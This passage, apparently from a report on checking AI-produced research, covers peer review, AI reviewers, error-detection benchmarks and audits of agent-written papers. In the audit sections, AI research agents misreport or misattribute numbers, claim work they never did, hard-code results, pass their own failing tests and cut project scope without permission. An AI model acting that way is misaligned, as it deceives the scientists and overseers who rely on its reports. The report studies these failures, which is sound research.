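Checking attribution also depends on readers who know the literature. Three systems solved a First Proof problem about Möbius bands by following a recent paper by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem. Two of the solutions used his labels for points without citing the paper, and one of those followed parts of it line by line. The third cited it only as background for a different part of the argument. Abouzaid and colleagues observe that a human author would have been accused of plagiarism. Another solution was harder for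 the referees to verify because it called results from recent papers "standard" without citing them.

Similar complaints followed OpenAI's August release, despite its Lean proofs. According to mvidmar in the newsletter *The AI Architect*, the mathematician Steven Miller says that the sphere-packing proof reuses an argument from his 2016 paper without citing it, and Francesco Fournier-Facio has raised a similar concern about another of the ten results. Both noticed this by reading. These are allegations, but they concern attribution, which Lean's kernel does not check.

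People may also not understand a proof that has been formally checked. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen discusses one of the August results, a stronger version of a theorem he proved in 2016. He presumed the proof was correct because it reportedly had a Lean formalisation, but said he would need time to digest it. He could see that it began where his paper had stopped and overcame the limits of his method with techniques from other fields. OpenAI had also supplied a document with the model's reasoning, which he found interesting but opaque.

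In November 2026, Alpöge announced that, working with Claude, he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about prime numbers. According to Liu, Alpöge released a Lean formalisation of about 17 million lines and a short explanatory note instead of a conventional paper. The formalisation is too long for anyone to read, but people can still find out whether the theorem is true, because a kernel can check the proof and the statement takes only a few lines with Mathlib's definitions. However, mathematicians also use proofs to learn methods that work on other problems, and for that somebody has to turn the formal proof into an argument that people can follow.

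## AI-written research papers: what reviewing the manuscript can find

A paper about an experiment reports evidence that exists elsewhere, whereas a mathematical proof contains all the evidence for its theorem. When an AI runs an experiment and writes it up, the paper is the AI's justification. Checking the paper against the data, the code and the *logs* (automatic records of what the programs did) can show whether it describes the experiment accurately. Peer reviewers, the researchers who advise a journal or conference on which papers to accept, mostly judge the paper itself.

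Reviewers normally receive the manuscript, perhaps with an appendix and a link to the code. They seldom see logs and almost never rerun anything. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues call code a blind spot of peer review, because working through an unfamiliar codebase takes more time than volunteer reviewers usually have. Large machine-learning conferences ask authors to complete a reproducibility checklist, but people rarely test the answers, so the checklist is one more statement by the authors. The workload is also growing. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports that submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a main venue in the field, rose from 1,013 in 2018 to 19,619 in 2026.

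### The AI Scientist at a workshop

The best-known test of peer review on AI-written papers took place at an ICLR workshop in 2025. The Tokyo company Sakana AI and its university partners had built the AI Scientist, a system that uses existing language models to propose ideas, write code, run experiments and write papers. Yamada, Lange and colleagues submitted three of its papers with the organisers' consent, as they report in *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025). Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-written, but not which ones.

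One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which put it in the top 45% of submissions. The other two scored too low for acceptance. The team withdrew the successful paper, as it had agreed to beforehand, and the organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) later described the system and the experiment in *Nature*. People wrote that article, so it is not a case of *Nature* accepting a paper by the AI.

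The successful paper was about *compositional generalisation*, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. The AI Scientist added a term to a neural network's training to try to improve this ability. It tested the method on arithmetic expressions and reported that it did not help. The reviewers liked the clear negative result, which was the kind of result the workshop was for. They asked for a better explanation of why the method should have worked, and for tests on other tasks and kinds of network.

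The team also reviewed the paper, and unlike the reviewers it examined the code. It found several problems that neither of the two published reviews mentions:

- About 57% of the test data overlapped with the training data.
- In one figure, a network with an extra component called attention clearly outperformed the basic network, which contradicted the paper's claims.
- The caption of another figure misinterpreted the results.
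- The description of the method could make readers think that it acted on the network's hidden states, its running memory, when it acted on the representation of the input.

One of the published reviews makes the same mistake in describing the method. That reviewer reported a confidence of 4 on a 5-point scale. The other reviewer chose 2, which on the review form means that the reviewer quite likely did not understand central parts of the paper.

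The overlap between the training and test data was the only problem that reviewers needed the code to find. The contradiction between the figure and the claims was in the manuscript, so lack of access does not explain why they missed it. The overlap is the most serious problem, though, because a network that has seen an expression in training can remember the answer, and the test then measures memory as well as generalisation. The method might have shown no benefit because it does not work, or because the test could not detect the benefit. Yamada and colleagues still considered the paper technically sound and borderline for acceptance at a workshop, which seems generous.

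### What the acceptance shows

The scores show that in 2025 an AI system could write a short paper that specialists thought worth discussing. According to Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*, the system did this within 15 hours for an estimated $140. But the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. At the workshop's rate, at least one of three average papers would get in 97% of the time (1 − 0.3³). Jodi Schneider, an information scientist quoted in the article, said that a mediocre graduate student could surely get one paper in three accepted at such a venue.

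A high acceptance rate also limits how strongly acceptance can support a paper's correctness. Suppose half of the submissions to a workshop have a serious flaw. Even if the reviewers accept every sound paper, they must also accept 40% of the flawed ones to reach an overall rate of 70%. The likelihood ratio of an acceptance is then at most 2.5, and an accepted paper has at most a 71% chance of being sound. The real share of flawed submissions is unknown. This is not a criticism of the organisers, since workshops exist partly to discuss unfinished work.

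People had also filtered the AI's output before any reviewer saw it. The system proposed about 40 ideas, and the team chose three, ran each several times, and submitted the best manuscript for each. According to Lu and colleagues, one criterion was whether the code correctly implemented the idea and ran without errors. They argue that the filtering only saved money, since the same papers would have existed without it. That is right if the question is whether the system can produce one acceptable paper. But deciding how far to trust an AI-written paper that has passed review requires knowing how many bad ones would also pass, and three selected papers can't show that.

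The system did some filtering itself, treating an experiment as free of bugs if the code ran without crashing and a model that can read images found nothing wrong with the charts. Neither check would detect overlap between the test data and the training data. A process like this can favour papers that look right, much as training on approval does, though nobody trained the model on reviewers' verdicts.

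Other AI-written papers have been through review. Scientific American reports that the company Intology claimed a paper by its system Zochi was accepted into the main proceedings of a leading computational linguistics conference, a higher bar than a workshop. People verified that paper's results before submission and dealt with the reviewers. The Autoscience Institute says that ICLR workshops accepted papers by its system before the AI Scientist's.

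### AI reviewers compared with conference decisions

Lu and colleagues also built an AI reviewer, the Automated Reviewer, and compared its decisions with those of ICLR. Their human benchmark was an experiment at another conference, NeurIPS, that measured how well human reviewers agree with one another. The likelihood ratios below follow from the reported error rates.

| Reviewer | Accepted, of papers the conference accepted | Accepted, of papers the conference rejected | Likelihood ratio of an acceptance | Likelihood ratio of a rejection |
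|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers, NeurIPS 2021 | 48% | 17% | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Automated Reviewer, papers from 2017–2024 | 83% | 45% | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Automated Reviewer, papers from 2025 | 83% | 52% | 1.6 | 2.8 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that the Automated Reviewer performs about as well as people, because its *balanced accuracy*, the average of its accuracy on accepted and on rejected papers, was 66% on the 2025 papers, the same as for the human reviewers. But the AI reviewer accepted half of the papers that the conference had rejected, so its approval is weaker evidence of a paper's quality than a human reviewer's, though its rejection is stronger evidence against a paper. The AI and human reviewers were also assessed on papers from different conferences, so the comparison is rough.

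All of these ratios measure agreement with a committee that had also read the manuscripts, so none of them shows how often a reviewer accepts a false finding. The *Nature* article also reports that the AI Scientist's papers scored higher when newer models wrote them. The Automated Reviewer gave those scores, so the trend shows that the papers became more acceptable to an AI reader, but not whether they became more accurate.

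### How many errors readers find

To measure detection, researchers need papers or reports with known errors. *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* describes a study in which specialists with PhD-level training verified claims from AI-written research reports in their own fields. The researchers already knew the answers for some of these claims, and the specialists judged only 60.8% of those correctly without assistance. The difficulty apparently came from the work of checking rather than a lack of expertise, since a single claim could require reading long documents and comparing several of them.

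Published papers contain errors that nobody planted. *To Err Is Human* used an AI checker to look for objective mistakes in peer-reviewed papers from three machine-learning venues. The checker could propose a correct fix for 75.8% of the mistakes it found. Reviewers therefore miss some errors, but this study can't measure what share, because the errors they caught are no longer in the published versions.

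For a 2025 benchmark called SPOT, *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* collected 91 errors from 83 published papers. Each error was serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction, and the papers' authors helped confirm them. The best AI model of the time found only about 21% of them.

The strongest evidence in favour of automated review comes from economics, and it is much newer. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) listed the errors that can occur in studies of public policy, such as the effect of a tax or a subsidy, and tested how often AI models detect planted examples. The first reasoning models, about eighteen months earlier, had a *recall* (the share of errors found) of around 30%. The best models reached about 83% by February 2026, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, reached 99%.

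Suppose that false alarms are equally common in papers with and without an error. A report that finds nothing wrong then has a likelihood ratio of

P(no errors reported | paper is sound) / P(no errors reported | paper has an error) = 1 / (1 − recall)

The ratio rises from 1.4 at a recall of 30% to 6 at five-sixths and 100 at 99%. A clean report from the early models was almost worthless, while one from the newest would be very strong evidence that a paper is free of the errors on the list. If a checker raised many false alarms, people would still have to spend a lot of time investigating them. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured false alarms with an earlier model, not with the one that reached 99%.

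The abstract does not specify whether the models received only the paper or also its code and data. If they had only the paper, the 99% shows that careful reading can find nearly every error of these kinds. If they could also inspect the code and data, some of the improvement is due to independent evidence, and the 99% is weaker evidence of what a reviewer can find from the manuscript alone.

The 99% applies to papers with a single error. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that recall drops when a paper contains several, as bad papers often do. The models' confidence scores were also too unreliable for deciding when a person needs to look. The project is meant to check 1,000 economics papers that an AI system wrote between January and April 2026. The automated scans are complete, but the researchers were still analysing the results in September.

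### Planted errors and invented experiments

When researchers plant errors in a paper, they know what a reviewer should find. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 713 examples made by inserting errors that undermine a paper's key claims. The method's weakness is that the rest of the paper was written around the original, correct version, so an altered number or assumption may clash with a table, formula or conclusion elsewhere and reveal the error.

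A natural error can be harder to see than a planted one. If researchers make a coding mistake at the start of a project, every table and conclusion follows from it, so the manuscript is internally consistent. The overlapping data in the AI Scientist's paper was an error of this kind. A model that finds 99% of planted errors may therefore find a smaller share of natural ones, though nobody can say how much smaller without a comparable set of natural errors. SPOT's 21% can't be used to estimate the difference, because SPOT tested models from 2025 and most of the improvement came later.

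Invented experiments are an even harder problem. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott imagine an AI-written paper that claims to have downloaded data from the US Census Bureau, run a standard regression and found that a policy had a positive effect of 15 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.02. A reader can check part of this with arithmetic. In the usual test, an effect of 15 points with that p-value implies a standard error of about 6.4 points. If the table gives 10, the p-value should be about 0.13, and something is wrong. But if the table gives 6.4, the reader has learned only that the numbers agree, because an AI could easily calculate 6.4 without ever downloading the data.

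A true report and a well-made invention can be identical word for word, so even a skilled reader can't always tell them apart from the text alone. Reviewers can catch careless inventions, such as impossible numbers or references that do not exist, but somebody has to obtain the data or the records to catch careful ones. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) compares an AI reviewer's scores with reviews that also take the underlying files into account, and concludes that the AI reviewer "cannot be trusted in isolation". A Carnegie Mellon audit that went beyond the final manuscripts identified integrity defects in 114 of 135 AI-written papers, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026).

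Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, distinguishes two kinds of filtering. *Integrity filtering* checks whether a paper is what it claims to be, for example that its citations exist and that its code reproduces its numbers. Hullman thinks current AI is well suited to this. *Epistemic filtering* uses signs such as robustness, or whether the analysis was registered in advance, to decide which research is good. Hullman objects that these signs are too weakly justified. For example, a result that holds on many datasets may be a real effect, or all the datasets may share the same leak between training and test data.

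AI reviewers can also be gamed, and some researchers want to keep them out of peer review until they resist gaming. Hullman replies that they never will, because authors will adapt to whatever a reviewer rewards. This is persuasive when authors can earn the reward without doing better research, but less so when the reviewer reruns the code, because authors can pass that check only by supplying code that produces the reported numbers, though those numbers may still be wrong.

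### Judging research before anyone does it

Reviewers sometimes have to judge research that has not been done yet, such as when they decide which proposals to fund, so they have no logs to inspect and nothing to rerun. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can judge proposals in AI safety, where many questions have no agreed measure of success. Experienced researchers compared 92 pairs of proposals and judged which proposal in each pair was better. They discussed their disagreements before revising their scores, and the benchmark includes only judgments in which they reported strong confidence.

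Even with these precautions, the estimated agreement among people was 77%. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and a sample of 92 has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so this is weak evidence that the model had any ability to choose as experts do.

The 77% is how often experts agree, so it doesn't measure accuracy either. No one has carried out all the proposals to find out which experts were right. A model could in principle disagree with the experts and judge the proposals more accurately.

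*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI research proposals with papers published in 2026. AI agents wrote the proposals after reading a research area's literature up to 2025, and the papers came from the same research community. In a blind review, experts rated the AI proposals below the human papers, with the smallest gap in presentation and the largest in expected success. So, at least in the experts' opinion, good presentation is a poor guide to whether an AI's idea will work. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI because it includes only human ideas that became papers.

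When researchers can measure a result, they don't have to guess which proposal is better. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents propose training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy. The researchers ranked the methods by their measured effect on public benchmarks, so a persuasive description could not raise a method's rank. The best methods significantly reduced the failures while largely preserving the models' general abilities.

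Although the agents did not write the benchmarks, they were trying to improve the scores, and a method can do that without reducing the underlying problem. Anthropic acknowledges that such evaluations are only proxies for misalignment in real use, and that the researchers did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

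## AI-written research papers: what logs, code and reruns find

A reviewer who has only the manuscript often cannot tell a true report from a carefully fabricated one. With the files behind the paper, the reviewer can also compare it with its logs and code, rerun the code, or redo the study on new data.

### What each kind of check can catch

If an AI reports that a new training method raised a model's accuracy from 70% to 74% on a 200-question test, the report could mislead in at least four ways. The AI may never have run the experiment. It may have run it, obtained 71% and written 74%. A coding error may have put some of the test questions into the training data. Or the experiment may have gone as described, and the improvement may have been luck. Four points is 8 questions, and the score of a model with a true accuracy of 70% typically varies by about 3 points from one set of 200 questions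 to another.

Genuine logs would expose the first two problems, because they would show either no run or a run that scored 71%. Rerunning the code would usually expose them too, and would also reveal a log that the AI had altered. But running the same code on the same data would repeat the coding error and the lucky result. Ruling out luck requires new questions, and with 5,000 of them the typical variation falls to about 0.6 points.

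| Error | Compare paper with logs and code | Rerun the code | Redo the study with new data and new code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented experiment | Yes, if the logs are genuine | Usually, unless the code contains the invented result | Only if the invented result is also false |
| Misreported number | Yes | Yes | Only if the number is far from the truth |
| Coding error | If a reader notices it in the code | Rarely | Usually |
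| Chance finding | Sometimes, if the logs show many attempts and the paper reports one | Rarely | Usually |

The National Academies use "reproduction" for rerunning a study's code and "replication" for repeating the study on new data. The audits of AI-written papers described below compared papers with their files, and one also reran code, but none attempted replication. Logs are only partly independent evidence, because an agent working alone on a computer can usually edit them.

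### 135 papers and the records behind them

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents can carry out research that a scientist wants done. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. One project was to find how much hardware noise a quantum computing method can tolerate before its output fails. The scientists also set the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents attempted all 15 projects and submitted a paper, code and logs for each.

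The agents received the original paper, its code and data, powerful computers and internet access, and they had no time limit. When an agent stopped, the researchers restarted it to review its work, up to five times. The instructions also listed the rules of conduct, including that every number in the paper must trace to a log entry.

An AI judge, running on GPT-6 Astra, then graded the submissions for integrity, completeness and whether they met the scientist's standard. To pass on any of these, a submission had to satisfy every item on a list. Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed on integrity, 134 were incomplete and none met the scientist's standard. (These are the same 114 papers that EconoTimes reported on.)

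| Agent's model | Passed every integrity item, of 15 papers | Passed at least 90% of items, of 15 papers | Average share of integrity items passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 13 | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 9 | 88.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 9 | 90.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 66.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 0 | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 0 | 59.5% |
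| Kimi K3 | 0 | 0 | 57.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 0 | 54.4% |

The strict rule explains some of the failures, since 31 submissions would pass if 90% of the items were enough. It doesn't explain the results of the six lowest-scoring agents, which failed at least a third of the items on average. The best agent failed on only 4 of 15 papers, well below the overall failure rate of 84%. Claude Opus 5.5 did far better than Claude Opus 5, so that overall rate could soon be out of date.

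Lee and colleagues sorted the integrity failures into seven kinds, and many submissions had several:

- The paper did not match its code (90 submissions).
- Reported numbers contradicted the records (85).
- The paper claimed work that the agent had not done (68).
- The agent used data during development that it should have kept for the final test (23).
- Comparisons or conclusions were misleading (21).
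- The paper misreported the results of the method used for comparison (15).
- The code contained a fixed number that the paper presented as a computed result (2).

A reader of the manuscript would have had little chance of noticing the first three unless the text happened to contradict itself.

### How the agents checked their own work

The agents assessed their own submissions before finishing. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs and found lenient self-checks in 58. Agents treated a narrow check as proof of a broader claim, or accepted a result despite evidence against it.

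In one run, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings each. The program it wrote to launch the experiments included these families at only one of the settings. It then wrote a second program to look for missing runs, but this program took its list from the launcher instead of the original plan. It reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, although four planned experiments had never started. The agent relied on the same report in later reviews, so those reviews also missed the four experiments.

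Another agent was developing a formula for simulating how atoms move. It wrote a test that compared two versions of the formula and required them to differ by less than 0.0001. The largest difference was 0.0001185, and the test printed "FAIL". In its next message, the agent attributed the difference to rounding in an output file and declared the formula validated. The agent had chosen the limit itself and did not test the rounding explanation, though that explanation could be right and the difference is tiny. In its final check, the agent looked for leftover processes and unfinished placeholders, confirmed that the PDF existed, and printed that the task was complete.

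In 34 of the 64 runs, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement but carried on without fixing the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, found that its method did worse than the existing one when fitted to the full dataset, and wrote the paper around that result. The agent failed to do what the scientist asked, but a paper that openly reports such a result is not misleading. In 21 runs, the agent reduced the scope of the project without permission.

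### How reliable the judge was

GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the model behind the most successful agent, so its verdicts need checking against other evidence. Lee and colleagues asked scientists to criticize three AI-written follow-ups to the scientists' own papers. The grading lists covered 94% of the 133 major weaknesses the scientists named, and the judge's verdicts matched the scientists' criticisms on 83% of those covered. Agreement was 100% for the 41 criticisms about whether a paper had achieved its goal and 64% for criticisms of scientific quality and impact.

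This comparison shows that the judge finds many of the faults that experts find. It does not measure how often the judge reports a fault where there is none, because the scientists' criticisms were the only standard. The questions also did not cover whether numbers matched the logs, so the comparison supports the scientific grades more than the 114 integrity failures.

The judge was fairly consistent. When it graded 52 submissions four times each, it gave the same overall grade every time for 86.5% of them, compared with 57.7% when Claude Opus 5.5 was the judge. In the published results, an item passes only if at least three of four verdicts agree.

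Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, regraded 30 of the submissions with Claude Opus 5.5. It ranked the three groups of agents (OpenAI, Anthropic and open-weight models) in the same order as GPT-6 Astra had, so favouritism towards OpenAI's models does not seem to explain the ranking. But it passed twice as many submissions. If that held for the whole benchmark, about 93 of the 135 submissions would fail instead of 114, still more than two-thirds. The sample is too small for a precise correction, but the exact number of failures clearly depends on the judge.

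### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that most of the unsupported numbers were real but came from a different experiment, measure or run, although commentary on these results tends to describe the agents as inventing data. They labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand, looking for each one in the agent's result files. About four in five of the numbers without proper support were in the files, and the rest were missing, though an agent may have computed some of those without saving them.

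One paper stated that an encoder working from raw sensor data had obtained a value of 0.1000. That value occurs 24 times in the agent's files, but the human labellers found no entry that gave it as the result the paper described. The closest match in wording was a configuration setting chosen before the experiment.

Searching the files for a number is therefore almost useless against this kind of error, since 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers passed such a search. Even if every correctly reported number passed, a match would be at most 1.15 times as likely for a correctly reported number as for a misattributed one.

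Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter checker, which works as follows:

1. It takes a number from the paper together with the surrounding words, or the row and column labels if the number is in a table.
2. It finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the same value.
3. It scores how many words the entry's label and the paper's wording have in common, with a penalty for long, generic labels.
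4. It repeats the search with up to ten slightly different values as decoys. It certifies the number only if the score is high enough and beats that of every decoy.

For example, one paper reported that a "half-chain entropy" rose to 0.8749 bits. The files contained the entry "half_chain_entropy_bits" with the value 0.87487, no decoy scored as high, and the checker certified the number. The human labellers agreed with the checker on 78 of the 85 numbers it certified (92%).

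A certificate from this checker is good evidence that a number came from the right run, but the checker certified only about 23% of the numbers in the papers. Most of the uncertified numbers were also traceable (57% in one sample and 72% in another), so treating them as false would be wrong more often than right. An AI verifier given the same evidence recognised more of the traceable numbers but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

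Misattributed results can mislead a reader as badly as invented ones. If a paper reports one method's accuracy under another method's name, the comparison between them is wrong even though both experiments took place. An investigator looking only for invented numbers would miss most of the errors.

### A paper that reads well and a file that contradicts it

Chen, Zhao and colleagues, in *FABSCORE*, used a coding agent to check AI-written papers in four steps:

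1. The agent lists the numerical results and figure labels in the paper as separate claims.
2. It compares each claim with the code and any stored logs.
3. If that does not settle the claim, it runs the relevant code.
4. It classes the claim as verified, unverifiable for one of two reasons, or one of three kinds of fabrication, which concern the data, the experiment or the reported result.

Chen and colleagues use "fabrication" to mean any mismatch between a paper and what its code does or produces. That includes honest programming mistakes, so the term is too strong for some of the cases.

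Comparing a paper with its result files can reveal discrepancies without a rerun. A paper by FARS, an automated research system from 2026, has a table that reports a difference of about 10 percentage points in the true positive rate, the share of real cases that a method detects. The file of experimental results records a difference of 2.2 points for the same configuration, and no other result file supports a value near 10. The reported number is plausible, and the table gives a reader no reason to doubt it.

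FARS's overall record would not have raised suspicion either. Only 0.4% of its claims had mismatches, the lowest rate of any source that Chen and colleagues examined.

Another paper, submitted to a 2025 conference for AI-written research, reported that a method reached a goal within a limited number of steps in 85.5% of trials, give or take 4.5 points. The evaluation script produced this figure by adding random noise to a fixed success rate of 0.85. Rerunning the script would give about 85% again and appear to confirm the result, so only someone who read the code would learn that the trials had never been run.

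Across 144 papers, the agent verified 50.0% of 6,978 claims, could not settle 28.8% and classed 21.2% as fabricated. Most fabrications concerned the experiment, and the most common reason (44.6%) was a fixed or simulated value in place of something the paper described. Of the 206 misreported results, 86% contradicted stored records and only 10% were found by rerunning code. The agent ran code only when reading had not settled the matter, but comparing papers with their logs still seems to catch many errors with little effort.

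Lee and colleagues found only two submissions that presented fixed numbers as results. The papers in the two studies came from different systems and tasks, and the agents in *Into the Unknown* had explicit instructions about conduct, so it is hard to say whether newer agents have stopped using fixed numbers this way.

Pairs of human experts tested the method by examining the fabrications it reported in 30 papers. They confirmed 142 of the 144 reported by Claude Code (98.6%) and 270 of the 337 reported by Codex (80.1%). The experts could see the agent's explanations, which may have made them more likely to agree, though they rejected 67 of Codex's reports. Chen and colleagues chose Claude Code for its precision and did not measure how many fabrications it missed. If the two agents divided the papers into claims in the same way, Claude Code found at most 53% of the fabrications (142 confirmed,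 against 270 for Codex), and the true rate is higher than 21.2%.

The conference papers also had reviews written by AI. The agent found 1,027 fabricated claims in 38 of these papers, and the AI reviews had raised concerns about only 142 of them (13.8%). Of the reviews that noticed a problem, 63% relied on contradictions within the paper and 4% on a mismatch between text and code. The comparison is somewhat harsh on the reviewers, because they were 2025 systems and because one faulty script can invalidate dozens of numbers, which a reviewer would not normally object to one by one. Still, they missed most of the claims mainly because they judged the text without analysing the code.

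### People and AI reproducing social science

Checking code takes skill as well as access to the code. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026), Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams that tried to reproduce published results from leading social science journals. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and in the rest ChatGPT led the work with minimal human oversight. The teams also looked for coding errors and proposed further robustness tests.

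Human-only teams reproduced 94% of the results, AI-assisted teams 91% and AI-led teams 37%. The first two groups performed similarly on most other measures, but the human-only teams found significantly more major coding errors. AI-led teams found fewer errors of every kind, proposed weaker tests and took longer.

The random assignment makes this good evidence about the tools the teams used, but it is weaker evidence about AI in late 2026. Brodeur and colleagues also call the 37% a lower bound. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured rapid improvement in detecting planted errors, and the cheapest way to find half of the errors became about 90 times cheaper in a year. But detecting a known type of error is a different task from getting somebody else's code to run, so this progress doesn't show what an AI-led team would achieve now. The finding that AI assistance brought no benefit may also be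 out of date, though it is a useful warning that a person with an AI assistant may find fewer serious errors than a person without one.

A failed reproduction can also be very misleading. With a 37% success rate, the AI-led teams failed to reproduce 63 of every 100 results. If 94 of every 100 are reproducible, as the human-only teams' rate suggests, then at least 57 of those 63 were reproducible. About nine in ten of the AI-led teams' failures were therefore due to the team rather than the paper.

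### How papers by people compare

Published papers by people often fail similar checks. According to The New York Times (2026), SCORE, a project on the reliability of social and behavioural research, reran the original authors' code for 143 papers and got completely different results for about 9% of them and only roughly the same results for another 14%. Brodeur told the newspaper that some of the coding errors he had found in his own work were "crazy".

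Machine-learning papers do worse, partly because rerunning them takes much more computing. In July 2026 the company SAI, co-founded by the University of Chicago computer scientist Chenhao Tan, used AI agents to audit all 168 papers chosen from 23,918 submissions for oral presentation at ICML, one of the field's main conferences. SAI's system read each paper, downloaded the code, models and data where it could, ran the experiments and compared the output with the paper's claims.

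SAI completed 105 full reruns, according to *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. SAI reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers and more than 80% in only 8. The median paper had 28% to 30% of its claims reproduced. Causes of failure included missing files, broken software dependencies, incomplete instructions and results that did not match. 程's *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (2026) gives the same counts of 34 and 8, but out of 92 papers with at least five checkable claims, so the share above 80% is 8% or 9%, depending on the account. 程 also calls the other 58 papers impossible to reproduce, which is an overstatement because that group would include a paper with 39% of its claims reproduced.

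The audit found some plain errors. One paper's main selling point was that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released version had trained 6.31%. Another paper contained a table of reliability scores from an AI judge, but its code included neither the judge nor any script that could produce the scores.

Iversen and colleagues used an AI agent to audit the code behind 100 randomly chosen papers from NeurIPS 2025. Thirteen papers had no code to retrieve. In the other 87, the agent reported 609 discrepancies, mostly incomplete code and mismatches between the paper's description and the code. The agent could connect every result it traced to code for only 8% of the papers. Eleven researchers checked 120 of the reported discrepancies and judged 10% to be incorrect or trivial.

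Mismatches between text and code, the most common failure in *Into the Unknown*, are therefore common in ordinary conference papers too. But none of these studies applied the same test to AI-written and human-written papers, so the 84% failure rate cannot be compared with the figures from ICML or NeurIPS. Many authors at recent conferences have probably also used AI for their code or text, so their papers are an imperfect human baseline.

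### Why a failed reproduction does not prove a claim false

A rerun can fail for reasons unrelated to the claim. Four of the ICML papers depended on AI models that their providers have since withdrawn, so no one can repeat those experiments exactly. Cost is another obstacle. 机器之心 cites SAI's estimate that a full rerun of one paper costs about $8,900 at the median, more than $100,000 for 17 of the papers, and nearly $2.2 million for the most expensive. When SAI left out experiments that it had not run, had stopped early or could not fit on its hardware, the median share of reproduced claims rose from under a third to between 42% and 50%.

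Missing materials make AI studies much harder to reproduce. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* describes an attempt to repeat 30 highly cited AI studies. The researchers dropped eight because they could not get the data or hardware. Of the other 22, they fully reproduced six and partly reproduced five. They at least partly reproduced 86% of the studies that had shared both code and data. Authors who share their files may also be more careful, so sharing may not explain the whole difference.

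People who attempt the same reproduction can also disagree. In *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, Abid describes an event run by the company Hugging Face, where 1,221 participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. For each of these, at least one team's result was misleading, and anyone who saw only that result would not have known.

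How much a failure should count against a claim depends on how often true claims fail in the same way. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of the claims in a field are true, and that a rerun fails for 60% of the true claims and 90% of the false ones. A failed rerun then lowers the probability that a claim is true from 80% to 73%. Now suppose that the code runs but gives a clearly different result, and that this happens for 5% of true claims and 50% of false ones. The probability then falls from 80% to 29%. If an audit combines both kinds of failure in a single score, readers can't easily tell how worried to be.

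A rerun that gets a different result may refute only the exact number. If it shows an improvement of 3 points where the paper reported 4, the method still helped. The evidence against the paper that advertised 0.77% is stronger, because anyone can count the trained parameters, and the count directly contradicts the claim.

Hullman describes reproducibility as a necessary but insufficient sign that research is valid. It is insufficient because a script with a hard-coded success rate of 0.85 reproduces perfectly. "Necessary" seems too strong if it means that the result must be repeatable today, since a claim about a withdrawn model may have been true when its authors tested it. A failed rerun still removes some of the reason to believe the claim, and when the model has been withdrawn, a reader has to rely on the authors' records or on a new study with an available model.

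## Case reports: AI discovery claims tested by outsiders

Audits of AI-written papers apply one method to many papers, which leaves little time for each. Outsiders have checked a few announced AI discoveries much more closely. They reexamined the measurements behind one, reran the programs behind another, and compared a third with their own unpublished work. In a fourth case, outside laboratories tested what an AI had designed.

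### New materials from a robotic laboratory

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California uses robots to mix and heat powders, and software to choose the recipes and analyze the products. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that in 17 days the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds, including oxides and phosphates. The targets came from calculations by the Materials Project and Google DeepMind that predicted the compounds would be stable.

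Nobody disputes that the robots made powders. The dispute is about what the powders were, and the evidence for that was X-ray diffraction. Atoms in a crystal form a pattern that repeats over some distance D, and X-rays of wavelength λ reflect strongly only at angles θ for which

sin θ = nλ / 2D

where n is a whole number. A chart of the reflections therefore has peaks at certain angles. The A-Lab's software compared the measured peaks with those calculated for the target compound, and adjusted the calculated pattern to see how well it could be made to fit.

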